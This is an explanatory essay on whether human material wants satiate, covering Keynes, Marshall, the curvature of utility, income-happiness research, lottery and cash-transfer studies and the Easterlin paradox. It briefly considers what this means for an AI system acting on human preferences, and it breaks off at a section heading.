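# Whether human material wants satiate, and what that means for AI that serves human preferences

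## What it means for wants to satiate

In economics and psychology, satiation is the point past which more of something, such as tea, living space or total income, adds nothing to the quantity being studied. That quantity may be what people spend, what they say they want, how happy they are or how well their lives go. Economists have long agreed that a person can have enough of any one good, but economists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether the same is true of consumption as a whole. Some expect people to reach an income at which they have what they want, while others expect new products and the wish to be ahead of one's neighbours to keep wants growing.

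The British economist John Maynard Keynes made the best-known forecast of satiation in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. Assuming eight for the sake of argument, he thought humanity would solve its "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, or at least come close, if there were no important wars or large growth in population. He thought people would still need some work to be contented, so he proposed sharing what remained in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

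An eightfold rise in a century takes growth of only 2.1% a year, and the United States has roughly managed it. Roberts, in *Imagine There's No Scarcity*, puts American output per head, after inflation, at about $9,000 in 1930 and $70,000 in 2025. The predicted leisure did not arrive on schedule, and the economist Kaushik Basu, in Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren*, judges that part of the forecast "far off the mark".

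Keynes had qualified his claim by dividing human needs into two classes. People feel absolute needs whatever the situation of others, and relative needs only if meeting those needs lifts them above others. He conceded that relative needs may be insatiable, "for the higher the general level, the higher still are they". Economists now call a good positional when its value to its owner depends on how it compares with what others have, as with the best view in town or a place at the most selective school. The number of best views stays the same even if everyone's income rises eightfold.

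Keynes considered absolute needs satisfied when people prefer to give their further energies to non-economic purposes. The test is what people choose, not whether they are happy, and he was far from sure that happiness would follow. He thought most of the idle rich of his day had "failed disastrously" to make good use of their freedom, and he expected something like a general nervous breakdown when everyone else gained the same freedom.

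### Four questions under one name

So a person could have enough by Keynes's test and still be miserable. The question of whether wants run out is really four questions:

- Spending: do people stop buying more as their incomes rise?
- Stated wants: do they stop saying that they would like more?
- Happiness: do they stop feeling better, or stop rating their lives more highly?
- Welfare: do they stop being better off?

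Different measures can give different answers about whether a person's wants have satiated. Suppose a surveyor's income doubles from $150,000 to $300,000, and she spends all of the increase, partly on a bigger house and partly on better medical care. An interviewer asks whether she wants anything more, and she says no. She rates her life 8 out of 10, the same as before the rise. Then a scan she could not have afforded earlier catches a tumour, and she lives ten years longer than she would have without it. Her stated wants have satiated, and so has her happiness, at least as the rating measures it. But her spending has not, and most people would say that ten more years at 8 out of 10 have made her better off.

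If her colleagues' incomes double too, and everyone puts the extra money into bidding for the same houses near the same school, each of them ends up in the house they would have had anyway, at twice the price. Spending rises as before, but only the people who sold the houses gain.

Another reason stated wants are hard to interpret is that they depend on what people have learned to want. In *Scarcity* (2009), the philosopher Rutger Claassen recounts the anthropological argument that hunter-gatherers lived in "societies of affluence". They consumed and worked little, but they seldom felt short of anything because their wants were modest. If that is right, people can have all they want at a very low income and lose that abundance as their income grows. But it would be odd to conclude that a person with few possessions and no medicine could not be made better off.

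### Marginal utility, satiation points and ceilings

The standard account of how a single want diminishes comes from the Victorian economist Alfred Marshall. In *Principles of Economics*, he wrote that people want endlessly many different things, but "there is a limit to each separate want". His example is a man buying tea at two shillings (24 pence) a pound. The man would pay ten shillings for a single pound a year rather than go without. He buys ten pounds but not an eleventh, which is worth only 21 pence to him. If tea were free, he would use about thirty pounds and no more.

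Marginal utility is the benefit of one more unit. Here it falls with every pound of tea and reaches zero at thirty pounds, which is the man's satiation point.

Marshall applied the law of diminishing utility to a person "without allowing time for any change in his character". Someone who hears a lot of good music may come to want more of it, and Marshall remarked that avarice and ambition are often insatiable. Because the law describes a person at one moment, it cannot by itself predict what people will want after a century of growth.

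A man who has enough tea can still want more money, because he can buy something else with it. Marshall thought that money also loses value at the margin as people get richer, so a clerk on £100 a year will walk to work through heavier rain than a clerk on £300 before paying for a ride. But the marginal value of money can keep falling without reaching zero. In *Exploring Post-Scarcity*, an interview from the British economic research institute NIESR, the economist Ed Cornforth moves from diminishing returns to a point at which having more of something will not increase welfare. This is true of cake, his example, but it does not follow for consumption as a whole. He also mentions the view that people will just find a new thing to consume.

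Economists usually describe the value of total consumption with a constant-elasticity formula:

u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η), with u(c) = ln c when η = 1

Here c is consumption, u(c) is the utility a person gets from it, and η (eta) sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls. That value, called marginal utility, is c^(−η), so a 1% rise in consumption lowers the value of the next dollar by about η percent.

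With log utility (η = 1), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, ln 2 or about 0.69, whether it takes someone from $20,000 to $40,000 or from $2 million to $4 million. Keynes's eightfold rise is three doublings, so it adds this amount three times. Each doubling takes twice as many dollars as the one before, but utility has no upper limit.

With η = 2 the formula becomes −1/c. The minus sign is harmless because only differences in utility matter. If today's consumption is 1, today's utility is −1. Utility cannot rise above 0 however large c becomes, so it is bounded, with a ceiling at 0. A tenfold rise in consumption takes utility from −1 to −0.1, which closes 90% of the distance to the ceiling. Another tenfold rise closes 90% of what is left. Keynes's eightfold rise would close 87.5% of the distance from its starting point.

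| η | Utility | Value of an extra dollar after a tenfold rise, compared with before | Ceiling | Distance to the ceiling closed by a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | c | 100% | none | – |
| 0.5 | 2√c | 32% | none | – |
| 1 | ln c | 10% | none | – |
| 1.5 | −2/√c | 3.2% | 0 | 68% |
| 2 | −1/c | 1% | 0 | 90% |
| 3 | −1/(2c²) | 0.1% | 0 | 99% |

The row for η = 0 describes linear preferences, where each extra unit of resources is worth as much as the last. Utility has a ceiling if η is above 1, but not if it is 1 or below. Even in the bottom row, though, there is no satiation point. A person with η = 3 still gains a little from every extra dollar and would always take another if it were free.

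The ceiling on utility limits which bets a person will accept. If a fair coin toss would either double her consumption for good or halve it, she is indifferent under log utility, because the gain and the loss are the same size. With η = 2 she refuses, and she would refuse any larger finite prize too. Halving her consumption would lower her utility from −1 to −2, a loss of 1, while any finite prize would raise it by less than 1, because the ceiling is 0.

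A person choosing between two certain incomes picks the larger whether her utility is ln c or −1/c, so her choice doesn't reveal η. Levin and Milgrom (2004) show in *Consumer Theory* that the problem is general. If we subtract from any utility function its value at some chosen level of well-being and cube the result, the new function ranks every option as the old one did, but the marginal utility of wealth at that level is now zero. Marginal utility therefore depends on both the preferences and the scale the economist picked for them. Measuring how steeply it falls requires evidence beyond ordinary purchases, such as choices under risk or people's ratings of their own lives.

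### Why demand theory assumes that people always want more

Textbook demand theory rules out satiation from the start. It assumes local non-satiation, which means that for any bundle of goods there is another bundle, as close to it as one likes, that the person prefers. In their lecture notes, Levin and Milgrom use this assumption for a modest purpose, to show that a shopper spends her whole budget. If she had money left after choosing her best affordable bundle, she could also afford a slightly different bundle that she prefers, so her choice would not have been the best. Economists call this result Walras' law and use it to work out how her purchases must respond when prices or incomes change.

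The assumption also supports the theorem that competitive markets are efficient, as Pettini and Musikanski point out in *Doomed to Consume?* (2022). If some people were satiated, they might keep goods that were useless to them but useful to others, and a market would have no way of getting them to sell.

All this assumes very little about psychology. The preferred bundle need not contain more of everything, and nobody has to feel happier. Utility may have a ceiling, since −1/c passes the test at every level of consumption. The economist can also choose what counts as a "good", and Levin and Milgrom mention a model with only two, consumption and leisure. In the axiom's sense, a contented citizen of Keynes's future who works fifteen hours a week is not satiated if he would rather have another free afternoon than another coat.

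Critics often read the axiom as a much stronger claim. Pettini and Musikanski take it to mean that "needs, wants and desires can never be satisfied", and call it a myth that economists have mistaken for human nature. This misreads the mathematics, but it is stronger as a complaint about how some economists talk. Claassen traces such talk to Lionel Robbins, who in 1932 defined economics as the study of scarce means and competing ends, and who saw endless wants as part of the human condition. Claassen separates the descriptive claim that wants always exceed means from the normative claim, often made alongside it, that people should respond by satisfying as many wants as they can. They could instead follow the Stoics and want less.

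David Gauthier, a philosopher whom Claassen discusses, gives the most careful defence of the descriptive claim. He argues that fulfilment comes from overcoming obstacles, so a life without obstacles would contain nothing worth doing. As long as people act, they have some end in view. That seems right, but it means only that people will always want something. They might want to learn the cello, and Gauthier's argument gives no reason to expect that they will want more material goods, such as a third car.

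### Choosing something and enjoying it

Economists once used "utility" for pleasure and now mostly use it for whatever people's choices reveal. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, gave the two meanings separate names. Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in a person's choices. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels. They imagine a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Every morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. The toasters have equal decision utility for him but very different experienced utility.

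People with intact memories make related mistakes. Kahneman and colleagues report an experiment with 682 colonoscopy patients. Doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute in a randomly chosen half. The extra minute was uncomfortable, though for many patients less painful than the minutes just before it. The half who had the extra minute rated the whole procedure as significantly less bad. How people remember an experience depends heavily on its worst and last moments and hardly at all on its duration, and people choose by what they remember. A minute of pain is very different from a lifetime of consumption, but the experiment makes it credible that people could go on choosing things that add nothing to how they feel. In that case, experienced utility would satiate while spending continued.

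The gap can also open when people make no mistake. Kimball and Willis (2023), in *Utility and Happiness*, argue that people often knowingly and without regret give up a pleasant state of mind, day after day, for some other goal. They treat felt happiness as the sum of a lasting baseline mood and short-lived elation at good news about one's life. On this theory, the elation from a pay rise soon fades, but the person still has more of what she wants. Unchanged answers on a happiness survey would then be weak evidence that she had stopped benefiting.

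Kimball and Willis observe that both measures of welfare rely on a person's own judgement, expressed in her choices or in her feelings, and that a case can be made for either. Kahneman and colleagues apply experienced utility only where a separate value judgement has already identified it as what matters. Much earlier, Marshall wrote in a footnote that if direct measurement were possible, desires and realised satisfactions would need separate accounts, which "might differ considerably", especially for desires connected with emulation. Since he could measure neither directly, he used the price that people would pay as a measure of both.

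Economists also disagree about whether satisfying a desire is always a gain. John Kenneth Galbraith argued in the 1950s that producers create many of the wants they then satisfy, and that such wants are less urgent than innate ones. Friedrich Hayek replied, in Claassen's account, that people also acquire their taste for literature from the society around them, and nobody thinks less of literature for it. Hayek's reply shows that a learned want can be worth satisfying, but it doesn't show how many are.

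### Why the question arises for AI

An AI system that acts on people's preferences amid abundance needs some view of what more resources would be worth to them, and the answer can depend on which utility formula it uses. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) models a society in which AI raises consumption by 10% a year at a 1% yearly risk of human extinction, and works out how long that society should accept the risk. Jones fits each formula to the same fact, that Americans today value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. With log utility, the society should continue for 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total chance of extinction is one in three. With η = 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%.

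American income per head has grown about 18-fold since 1870. A 55-fold rise from today's $40,000 or so of consumption would let the average person spend $2.2 million a year. People who already spend that much are a poor guide to what people would want if everybody could, because hardly anyone else can today. An AI serving such a population would have to extrapolate from what people want at much lower incomes.

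## Whether happiness stops rising at high incomes

Of the four things that might satiate, happiness has the best-known threshold. Money is supposed to stop making Americans happier at about $75,000 a year. The figure comes from Kahneman and Deaton's *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (2010), which draws on more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of US residents in 2008 and 2009. The survey measured well-being in two ways. For life evaluation, people placed their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. For emotional well-being, they answered yes or no to questions about the day before, such as whether they had smiled a lot or felt a lot of worry, sadness or stress.

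At high incomes, people's ratings of their lives kept rising with income, but their reports of how they felt the day before did not improve. People with household incomes of $90,000 to $120,000 rated their lives 0.23 points higher than people on $60,000 to $90,000, and people above $120,000 rated theirs another 0.23 points higher. But the top two groups reported equally good feelings, even though together they included more than 110,000 people. If feelings level off for everyone from $90,000 up, the plateau must begin somewhere below that. Kahneman and Deaton put it at about $75,000, the middle of the $60,000 to $90,000 group. They concluded that high income buys satisfaction with life but not happiness.

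Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, used an app to ask 33,391 employed American adults "How do you feel right now?" at random moments of the day. They gave 1.7 million answers on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". Average feeling rose almost linearly with the logarithm of household income, with no sign of a plateau. Each unit of log income was associated with an increase of 0.109 standard deviations up to $80,000 and 0.110 above it. The participants were not a representative sample, although their incomes closely matched the census.

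Killingsworth suspected that yes-or-no questions caused the plateau some studies had found, because someone who goes from content to delighted answers yes both times. In those studies, over 70% of answers from even the poorest people were already at the top of the scale for positive feelings.

Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the phone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023), they ranked the people in each income bracket from least to most happy and compared people of the same rank across brackets, rather than comparing averages. Among the least happy 15 to 20%, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off. In the middle of the ranking it kept rising steadily, and among the happiest it rose faster above $100,000 than below. The three researchers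 suggest that the unhappiness that remains at high incomes comes from things money does little to relieve, such as bereavement and clinical depression.

On this account, the 2010 plateau was real but occurred only among an unhappy minority. People with high incomes had averaged 89% of a perfect score on the old questions about positive feelings. Because of this ceiling effect, researchers could use the questions to distinguish unhappy people from everyone else, but not happy people from very happy ones.

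Bennedsen (2024), in a paper also called *Income and emotional well-being*, challenged the reanalysis, whose subtitle describes the conflict as resolved. He pointed out that it had tested for a bend only at $100,000, the old threshold adjusted for inflation. Using the same data, he found that a bend fitted best between $175,000 and $250,000, and that above it the line was flat at every level of happiness. The finding rests on three income brackets containing about 9% of the sample. His model also lets happiness jump at the threshold, so the flat part can sit higher than the end of the slope before it. Bennedsen calls for more research before drawing a definite conclusion. These data make it doubtful that feelings stop improving for most people at $75,000 or $100,000, but they are too limited to rule out a plateau at $200,000.

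Both sides agree that the effect is small. In the phone data, the typical person on $250,000 scored about five points out of 100 higher than the typical person on $15,000. In the Gallup data, as Killingsworth and colleagues note, a fourfold difference in income affected daily feelings less than a third as much as a headache did. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* lists studies of American time-use diaries and a German household survey in which people with higher incomes reported no more happiness in daily life.

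### What a straight line against log income means

Killingsworth's straight line does not mean that an extra dollar does as much for a rich person as for a poor one. It has the shape of log utility (η = 1), with a person's rating in place of utility, so each doubling of income goes with the same gain however many dollars it takes. In symbols,

rating = a + b ln y, so an extra dollar adds about b / y

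where y is income and b is the slope.

Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, estimated the slope from the ladder ratings of 1.5 million people in 158 countries between 2009 and 2019. They compared people in the same country and year and allowed for differences in age, sex, education, employment, marriage and health. The slope was 0.4 points per unit of log income. A doubling of income therefore goes with a rating about 0.28 points higher (0.4 × ln 2), and a tenfold rise with a rating about 0.92 points higher (0.4 × ln 10).

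Someone who earns $40,000 and rates her life 7 would need 3 / 0.4 = 7.5 more units of log income to reach 10 along this line. That means multiplying her income by e^7.5, or about 1,800.

| Income | Multiple of $40,000 | Rating on the line | Gain from an extra $1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 1 | 7.0 | 0.01 |
| $80,000 | 2 | 7.3 | 0.005 |
| $400,000 | 10 | 7.9 | 0.001 |
| $2.2 million | 55 | 8.6 | 0.0002 |
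| $72 million | 1,800 | 10.0 | 0.000006 |

The lower rows show the shape of the curve and shouldn't be taken as forecasts. Only 1% of the people in the sample had incomes above $75,000, after adjusting for household size. The multiple is also very sensitive to the slope. Without adjusting for country or personal circumstances, the slope is 0.57, and she would need about 200 times her income. If the slope were 0.2, she would need over three million times her income.

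The scale ends at 10, so at high enough incomes ratings would have to flatten whether or not lives were still getting better. A plateau near the top of the scale would therefore be weak evidence of satiation.

A curve of this kind looks flat at high incomes when income is plotted in dollars. Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, trace many claims of a satiation point, usually between $8,000 and $25,000 a head, to a casual look at such charts. They tested the claim on 155 countries by letting the slope of well-being against log GDP per person change at $15,000. If the claim were right, the slope would fall to zero above that level. Instead, it was more than twice as steep among the rich countries as among the poor ones, and other thresholds and surveys gave no better support for satiation.

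It is less clear that income explains why some rich countries are happier than others. When Oparina and colleagues controlled for social support, healthy life expectancy, freedom, generosity and corruption, the slope between income and happiness among 36 rich countries fell from 1.14 to 0.22 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Higher incomes may have paid for some of these things, in which case controlling for them hides part of income's effect. Alternatively, good institutions may have produced both the income and the happiness. Comparing countries also cannot show whether any one of them gets happier as its income grows.

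We also don't know that the curve is exactly logarithmic, and small departures from that shape affect whether there is a ceiling. *Inequality and Social Rank* uses an estimate by Layard and colleagues of η = 1.26, which would put a ceiling on utility. A tenfold rise in income would then close 45% of the distance to it. But the worldwide ratings suggest that the curve may depart from a logarithm in the other direction. A log line fits the poorest three-quarters of people well but predicts ratings that are too low for most of the rest. This would happen if η were somewhat below 1, in which case utility would have no ceiling. All of these estimates also assume that a step from 5 to 6 on the rating scale is as large an improvement as a step from 8 to 9, and nobody has found a way to check this directly.

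People with similar incomes report widely different levels of happiness. Ratings within the group of rich countries have a standard deviation of 1.94 points, about twice the gain associated with ten times the income. Among Killingsworth's participants, log income explained only about 3% of the variation in life satisfaction and less than 1% of the variation in momentary feeling.

Some communities report far higher life satisfaction than their incomes would predict. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* surveyed 2,966 people at 19 sites, most of them with money incomes below $1,000 a year per person. Their life satisfaction averaged 6.8 out of 10, and at four sites the average was above 8. Americans in the Gallup survey averaged 6.76 on the ladder. The questions differ, and people who hunt or farm for themselves consume more than their money incomes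 suggest. Still, these results make a fixed relationship between income and satisfaction hard to believe. They also fit the anthropologists' argument about hunter-gatherers with modest wants.

### People with millions

Few surveys include people rich enough to show whether happiness stops rising at very high incomes, so in 2024 Killingsworth compared the life satisfaction of his 33,000 participants with that of two wealthy groups from older studies. According to CBS News' *Yes, money can buy happiness*, people on about $30,000 or less averaged around 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, people on about $500,000 averaged above 5, and the multimillionaires came close to 6. Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of Killingsworth's business school, reports that the gap in life satisfaction between the wealthy and middle earners was nearly three times the gap between middle and low earners.

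This comparison extends the undisputed half of the 2010 result, that people with more money judge their lives to be better. The wealthy groups did not report their feelings from moment to moment, so we cannot use it to determine whether Bennedsen's plateau is real.

Even for life satisfaction, the comparison combines samples recruited in very different ways. The millionaires appear to come from the first survey in *The Amount and Source of Millionaires’ Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018), which covered 2,129 people in 17 countries with at least $1.5 million each. A market research firm recruited them for a bank, and only a quarter lived in the United States. The other group came from the Forbes list of the richest Americans. Donnelly and colleagues know of only one such sample, 49 people from the 1983 list.

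The wording of the questions differed too. Killingsworth asked people how satisfied they were, from "Not at all" to "Extremely". The millionaires rated how strongly they agreed with the statement "All things considered, I am satisfied with my life". A person who is quite content might strongly agree with that statement but not call herself extremely satisfied, so the wording could explain part of the gap.

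Within the millionaire survey, satisfaction varied little with wealth, averaging between 5.79 and 5.97 on a seven-point scale across four bands from $1.5 million up to $15 million and more. People with $8 million to $15 million have about five times as much as people with $1.5 million to $3 million. If satisfaction rose as fast with log wealth as it does with log income in the worldwide data, the richer group would score about 0.4 points higher, at least twice the difference in the survey. Extra millions may add less satisfaction, or people who already score almost 6 out of 7 may have too little room on the scale to show a gain.

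Being wealthy also differs from having a high income. More than a third of these millionaires reported personal incomes below $50,000, and they were no less satisfied than most of the others. Killingsworth told CBS News that it is an open question how wealth and income combine. He thinks money helps mainly by giving people control over their lives. In his 2021 data, people's sense of control accounted for 74% of the link between income and how they felt, though happier people may also feel more in control. In Nautilus' *Does More Money Make Us Happier?* he suggested that any limit to money's effect might come when people can do essentially anything they want, but few people in any of these studies had reached that point.

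### Lottery wins and cash transfers

The evidence so far compares richer people with poorer people, which overstates the effect of money if cheerful, healthy people tend to earn more. One check is to follow the same people as their incomes change. In British, Australian and German surveys that do this, Oparina and colleagues found slopes a quarter to a half as steep as those from comparing different people in the same surveys. These estimates are probably too low, because people misreport their incomes from one year to the next and many of the real changes are temporary.

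Lotteries are a better test, since chance picks the winners. Donnelly and colleagues recount the most famous study, from 1978, in which 22 winners of about $480,000 each were no happier than non-winners from the same areas and took less pleasure in ordinary things like watching television. But with only 22 winners, the study could easily have missed the gain that goes with a tenfold rise in income. When ratings vary between people by about two points out of ten, the average for 22 people is uncertain by more than 0.8 points in either direction.

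A later British study compared 137 people who had won between £1,000 and £120,000 with people who had won nothing and people who had won very small sums. The larger winners reported more mental stress in the year of the win and slightly better psychological health two years afterwards, according to the abstract quoted by Mother Jones (2006).

In the largest of these studies, the economists Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed 3,334 Swedish lottery players in 2016, just over 400 of whom had won at least 1.5 million kronor, or roughly $230,000. *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, from the Swedish Institute for Social Research, reports that the big winners were still more satisfied with their lives more than a decade later than people who had won little or nothing. They were much happier with their finances, but no happier with their health, family or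 friends. Oparina and colleagues describe the effect on life satisfaction as remarkably similar to the relationship they found between income and life satisfaction before any adjustments, in which a doubling of income goes with an increase of about 0.4 points out of 10. This similarity is good evidence that money causes much of the difference in life satisfaction between richer and poorer people.

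The Swedish results on feelings are weaker. The big winners called themselves slightly happier, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their answers about mental health showed no effect either, although according to a column in the NZ Herald, the same economists found in related work that winners had fewer prescriptions for mental health drugs. Kahneman and Deaton saw a similar pattern among high earners, whose judgements of their lives kept improving with income while their feelings did not. The Swedish study could also have had too few big winners to detect a modest gain.

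Randomized trials of cash transfers mostly involve poor people, for whom the log line predicts the largest gain per dollar. The results in poor countries broadly fit that prediction. *Cash transfer programs and young people's mental health* cites a meta-analysis of 45 studies with 116,999 people in Africa, Latin America and Asia. Transfers raised subjective well-being by 0.13 standard deviations and mental health by 0.07, and the effect grew with the size of the transfer relative to family income. On the life ladder, where the worldwide standard deviation is 2.4 points, a gain of 0.13 standard deviations would be about 0.3 points.

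*Paying for Happiness* (Kilburn, Handa and colleagues, 2018) studied 3,365 very poor households in Malawi, in a trial that gave monthly payments to households in a randomly chosen half of the village clusters. After a year's worth of payments, the heads of the households that received them were more satisfied with their lives and more hopeful about the future.

Brief cash payments may not improve well-being. *Alleviating time poverty among the working poor* reports a trial with 1,070 working mothers in a Nairobi settlement, some of whom received cash for three weeks. Their well-being improved, but no more than that of mothers in the control group.

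Trials in the United States have been less encouraging:

- Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *Does Income Affect Health?*, studied 1,000 low-income adults who received $1,000 a month for three years, alongside 2,000 who received $50. Stress fell a lot at first, but the University of Michigan's *Studies look at health, employment impacts of guaranteed income programs* (2024) reports that the gains in stress and mental health lasted only one year.
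- *Effects of unconditional cash transfers on family processes and wellbeing* compared mothers of newborns, all below the poverty line, who received either $333 or $20 a month. Over three years, the larger payment brought no improvement in standard measures of the mothers' well-being.

The result for the mothers is only weak evidence against the log line, because the line predicts a very small effect here. The extra $313 a month raises the income of a household on $20,000 a year by 19%, which at a slope of 0.4 predicts a gain of about 0.07 points out of 10. Chance alone produces differences of about 0.13 points between two groups in a trial of 1,000 people, so a trial of this size would probably miss the effect even if the line were exactly right.

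The other trial is harder to discount, because its participants did feel better at first, but the improvement disappeared while they were still being paid. They may have got used to the money, or begun to worry about the payments ending. The Swedish winners, whose gain in life satisfaction lasted, had money they could keep, and most still had a significant part of it ten years later.

An experiment by the psychologists Dwyer and Dunn, in which millionaires paid for cash gifts to randomly chosen people in several countries, gives evidence on whether money does less for people who already have more. According to the commentary *Inequality, well-being, and the problem of the unknown reporting function*, the gifts produced large gains in reported well-being that lasted at least six months, and poorer recipients gained more. The "reporting function" is the rule by which people turn how they feel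 into a number, and nobody knows its shape. If people need a bigger improvement in how they feel to go from 8 to 9 than from 4 to 5, part of the difference between richer and poorer recipients comes from the scale. None of these lotteries or trials set out to make rich people richer, so the case that money raises happiness above a few hundred thousand dollars a year still depends on comparisons like Killingsworth's.

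## Whether economic growth makes countries happier: the Easterlin paradox

Economic growth makes most people in a country richer together, which may do less for their happiness than getting richer alone, as a lottery winner does. Richard Easterlin, the first economist to study happiness data, raised this possibility in his 1974 article *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* He found that richer people were happier than poorer people, but that average happiness in the United States had risen and then fallen, with little sign of a trend over the whole period. No other country had enough years of data to check.

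The modern version of the paradox compares many countries. In *The Easterlin Paradox*, Easterlin and O'Connor (2022) write that richer people and richer countries are happier at any one time, but countries whose incomes grow faster in the long run do not get happier faster. By happiness they mean people's ratings of their lives as a whole, not their daily feelings.

The paradox allows for happiness to rise as a country grows richer. In Bangladesh, income per person grew by 4.3% a year from 1996 to 2018, and life satisfaction rose by about a point and a half on a scale from 1 to 10. This is no evidence against the paradox, because income and life satisfaction can rise together by coincidence. Testing the paradox requires comparing countries that grew quickly with countries that grew slowly.

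### How the test works

People's ratings of their lives move with the business cycle. In the recession of 2007 to 2009, American happiness fell to the lowest level on record, and it improved again as the economy recovered. Someone who looked only at the recovery would conclude that growth makes people happier. But over several cycles, income could keep climbing while happiness fell and returned to the same level each time. The test therefore needs series that cover at least one full cycle. Easterlin and O'Connor require 12 years and proceed in three steps:

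1. For each country, they fit a straight line to its average ratings. The slope is the average change in happiness per year.
2. They calculate the average yearly growth of GDP per person, after inflation, between the country's first and last surveys.
3. They fit a line across all the countries to see whether happiness rose faster where incomes did.

In symbols, the last step is

yearly change in happiness = a + b × growth rate in percent

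where b is the extra happiness per year that goes with one more percentage point of growth. If the paradox holds, b is close to zero.

Easterlin and O'Connor use two sets of surveys. The World Values Survey and its European counterpart go back to 1981 and provide usable data for 67 countries, over 27 years on average. But these surveys are infrequent, so a typical country's trend line is based on about five observations. The Gallup World Poll has asked the life-ladder question every year since 2005 and covers 123 countries, though none for more than 15 years. After leaving out some formerly communist countries, they estimate b at 0.001 in the first data set and 0.002 in the second, and neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero.

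Individual countries vary widely around these lines. In South Korea, income per person rose about sevenfold between 1982 and 2018, and the trend in life satisfaction rose by about a point. In Nigeria, income rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2018, and the trend fell by about a point. O’Connor (2026), in a review also called *The Easterlin Paradox*, uses cases like Nigeria to argue against the popular view that growth makes people happier only until a country reaches a comfortable income. If that view were right, happiness should have risen steeply in the poorest countries, but it didn't do so reliably. In the Gallup data, the relationship between growth and happiness was no stronger in 71 less-developed countries than in 25 rich ones.

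### The challenge and the replies

The best-known critics are Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers. In *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008), they used data from many more countries than Easterlin had in 1974 and found a clear positive link between a country's income and its average well-being. Later, with Daniel Sacks, they found that happiness also tended to rise within countries as incomes grew.

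Other economists have argued that if rich countries are happier today, they presumably became happier as they grew rich. In a longer 2020 version of their chapter, Easterlin and O'Connor reply that something other than income may have made these countries happy. Countries that industrialised early also tended to adopt employment and social insurance policies early, and they did not need to be rich to start. Germany began social insurance in the 1880s, when its income per person was below about $4,000 in today's terms, and Costa Rica adopted its social policies in the 1940s at about $3,000. These cases show that a poor country can start a safety net, but not that it can afford one as generous as a rich country's.

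Easterlin and O'Connor reply to the evidence on changes over time that Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers used periods that were too short. Sacks and his colleagues used the first four waves of the World Values Survey but not the fifth, which would have added five to seven years, so most of their series were only about a decade long. They also had up to 30 years of data from the Eurobarometer, a survey of European Union countries, but split it into ten-year segments. Even in those segments, the positive relationship was not statistically significant.

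The effect of growth on happiness seems to depend on the length of the period studied. Bartolini and Sarracino, whom Easterlin and O'Connor cite, found that the estimated effect shrinks as the period gets longer, and found no significant effect over 15 years or more. One possible reason is that people lose more happiness in a recession than they gain from an equally large recovery, an asymmetry that De Neve and colleagues found in international data. Easterlin and O'Connor suggest that debts explain part of it, since a person whose pay falls still owes the same mortgage.

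Changes in the surveys are another source of error. In two of the twelve survey rounds, interviewers asked about satisfaction with finances just before satisfaction with life as a whole, which may have led people to give money more weight. Adjusting for this question order changed some countries' trends noticeably but had little effect on the overall result. Two rounds in India offered only part of the usual answer scale, so Easterlin and O'Connor dropped them. O'Connor adds that the wording of the life ladder may make people think of power and wealth. If so, the Gallup data would overstate how closely happiness follows GDP.

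### The countries recovering from communism

The choice of countries affects the result more than the wording of the questions. When communism ended in Eastern Europe, output collapsed and people lost guaranteed jobs, health care and childcare. In 13 countries, including Slovenia, Ukraine and Albania, the happiness surveys began near the bottom of the slump or after it, so they recorded the recovery but missed most or all of the fall. Easterlin and O'Connor leave these countries out of their main test but keep ten others, such as Russia and Hungary, whose surveys cover most or all of the slump.

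| Countries in the values surveys | Number | Yearly growth in income per person | Change in life satisfaction per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering from communism, fall not recorded | 13 | 5.1% | +0.92 |
| Other transition countries, including China | 10 | 2.9% | +0.36 |
| Less-developed | 21 | 4.2% | +0.24 |
| Developed | 23 | 2.3% | +0.02 |

The 13 countries grew fastest and gained the most happiness, so including them raises b from 0.001 to 0.005. The Gallup surveys began too late to record the slump in any of the 27 transition countries they cover, so Easterlin and O'Connor leave out all 27. Including them raises b from 0.002 to 0.006. Easterlin had already argued in *Paradox Lost?* (2017) that mixing short-term recoveries with long-term trends makes a flat trend line slope upward.

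Another reason to treat the 13 countries separately is that their satisfaction rose by a similar amount whatever their growth rate, and if anything slightly less in the faster growers. One would expect this if people were recovering from a social upheaval. But 13 countries are too few to estimate precisely how satisfaction varied with growth. Their surveys also span 22 years on average, and some of them, such as Slovenia and the Czech Republic, ended up far richer than they had been under communism, so not all of their growth was recovery.

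The exclusions from the Gallup data are harder to justify. China is excluded, for example, even though its economy grew rapidly through the 1990s while Eastern Europe's collapsed. Albinsky (2022), in *Does economic growth meaningfully improve well-being?*, points out that India also moved gradually away from socialism, so one could reasonably exclude it too. Excluding India raises the estimated gain from a doubling of income from 0.17 points to 0.3. India affects the estimate this much because its income grew by almost 7% a year from 2006 to 2018 while its average ladder rating fell by more than a tenth of a point a year.

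Albinsky, who works for the charity Founders Pledge, got a similar increase by keeping India in and replacing the 2019 ratings with those from 2020. The pandemic makes 2020 an odd year to end a trend, but if changing one country or one year can nearly double the estimate, the original figure deserves little confidence.

### A hundred years for one point

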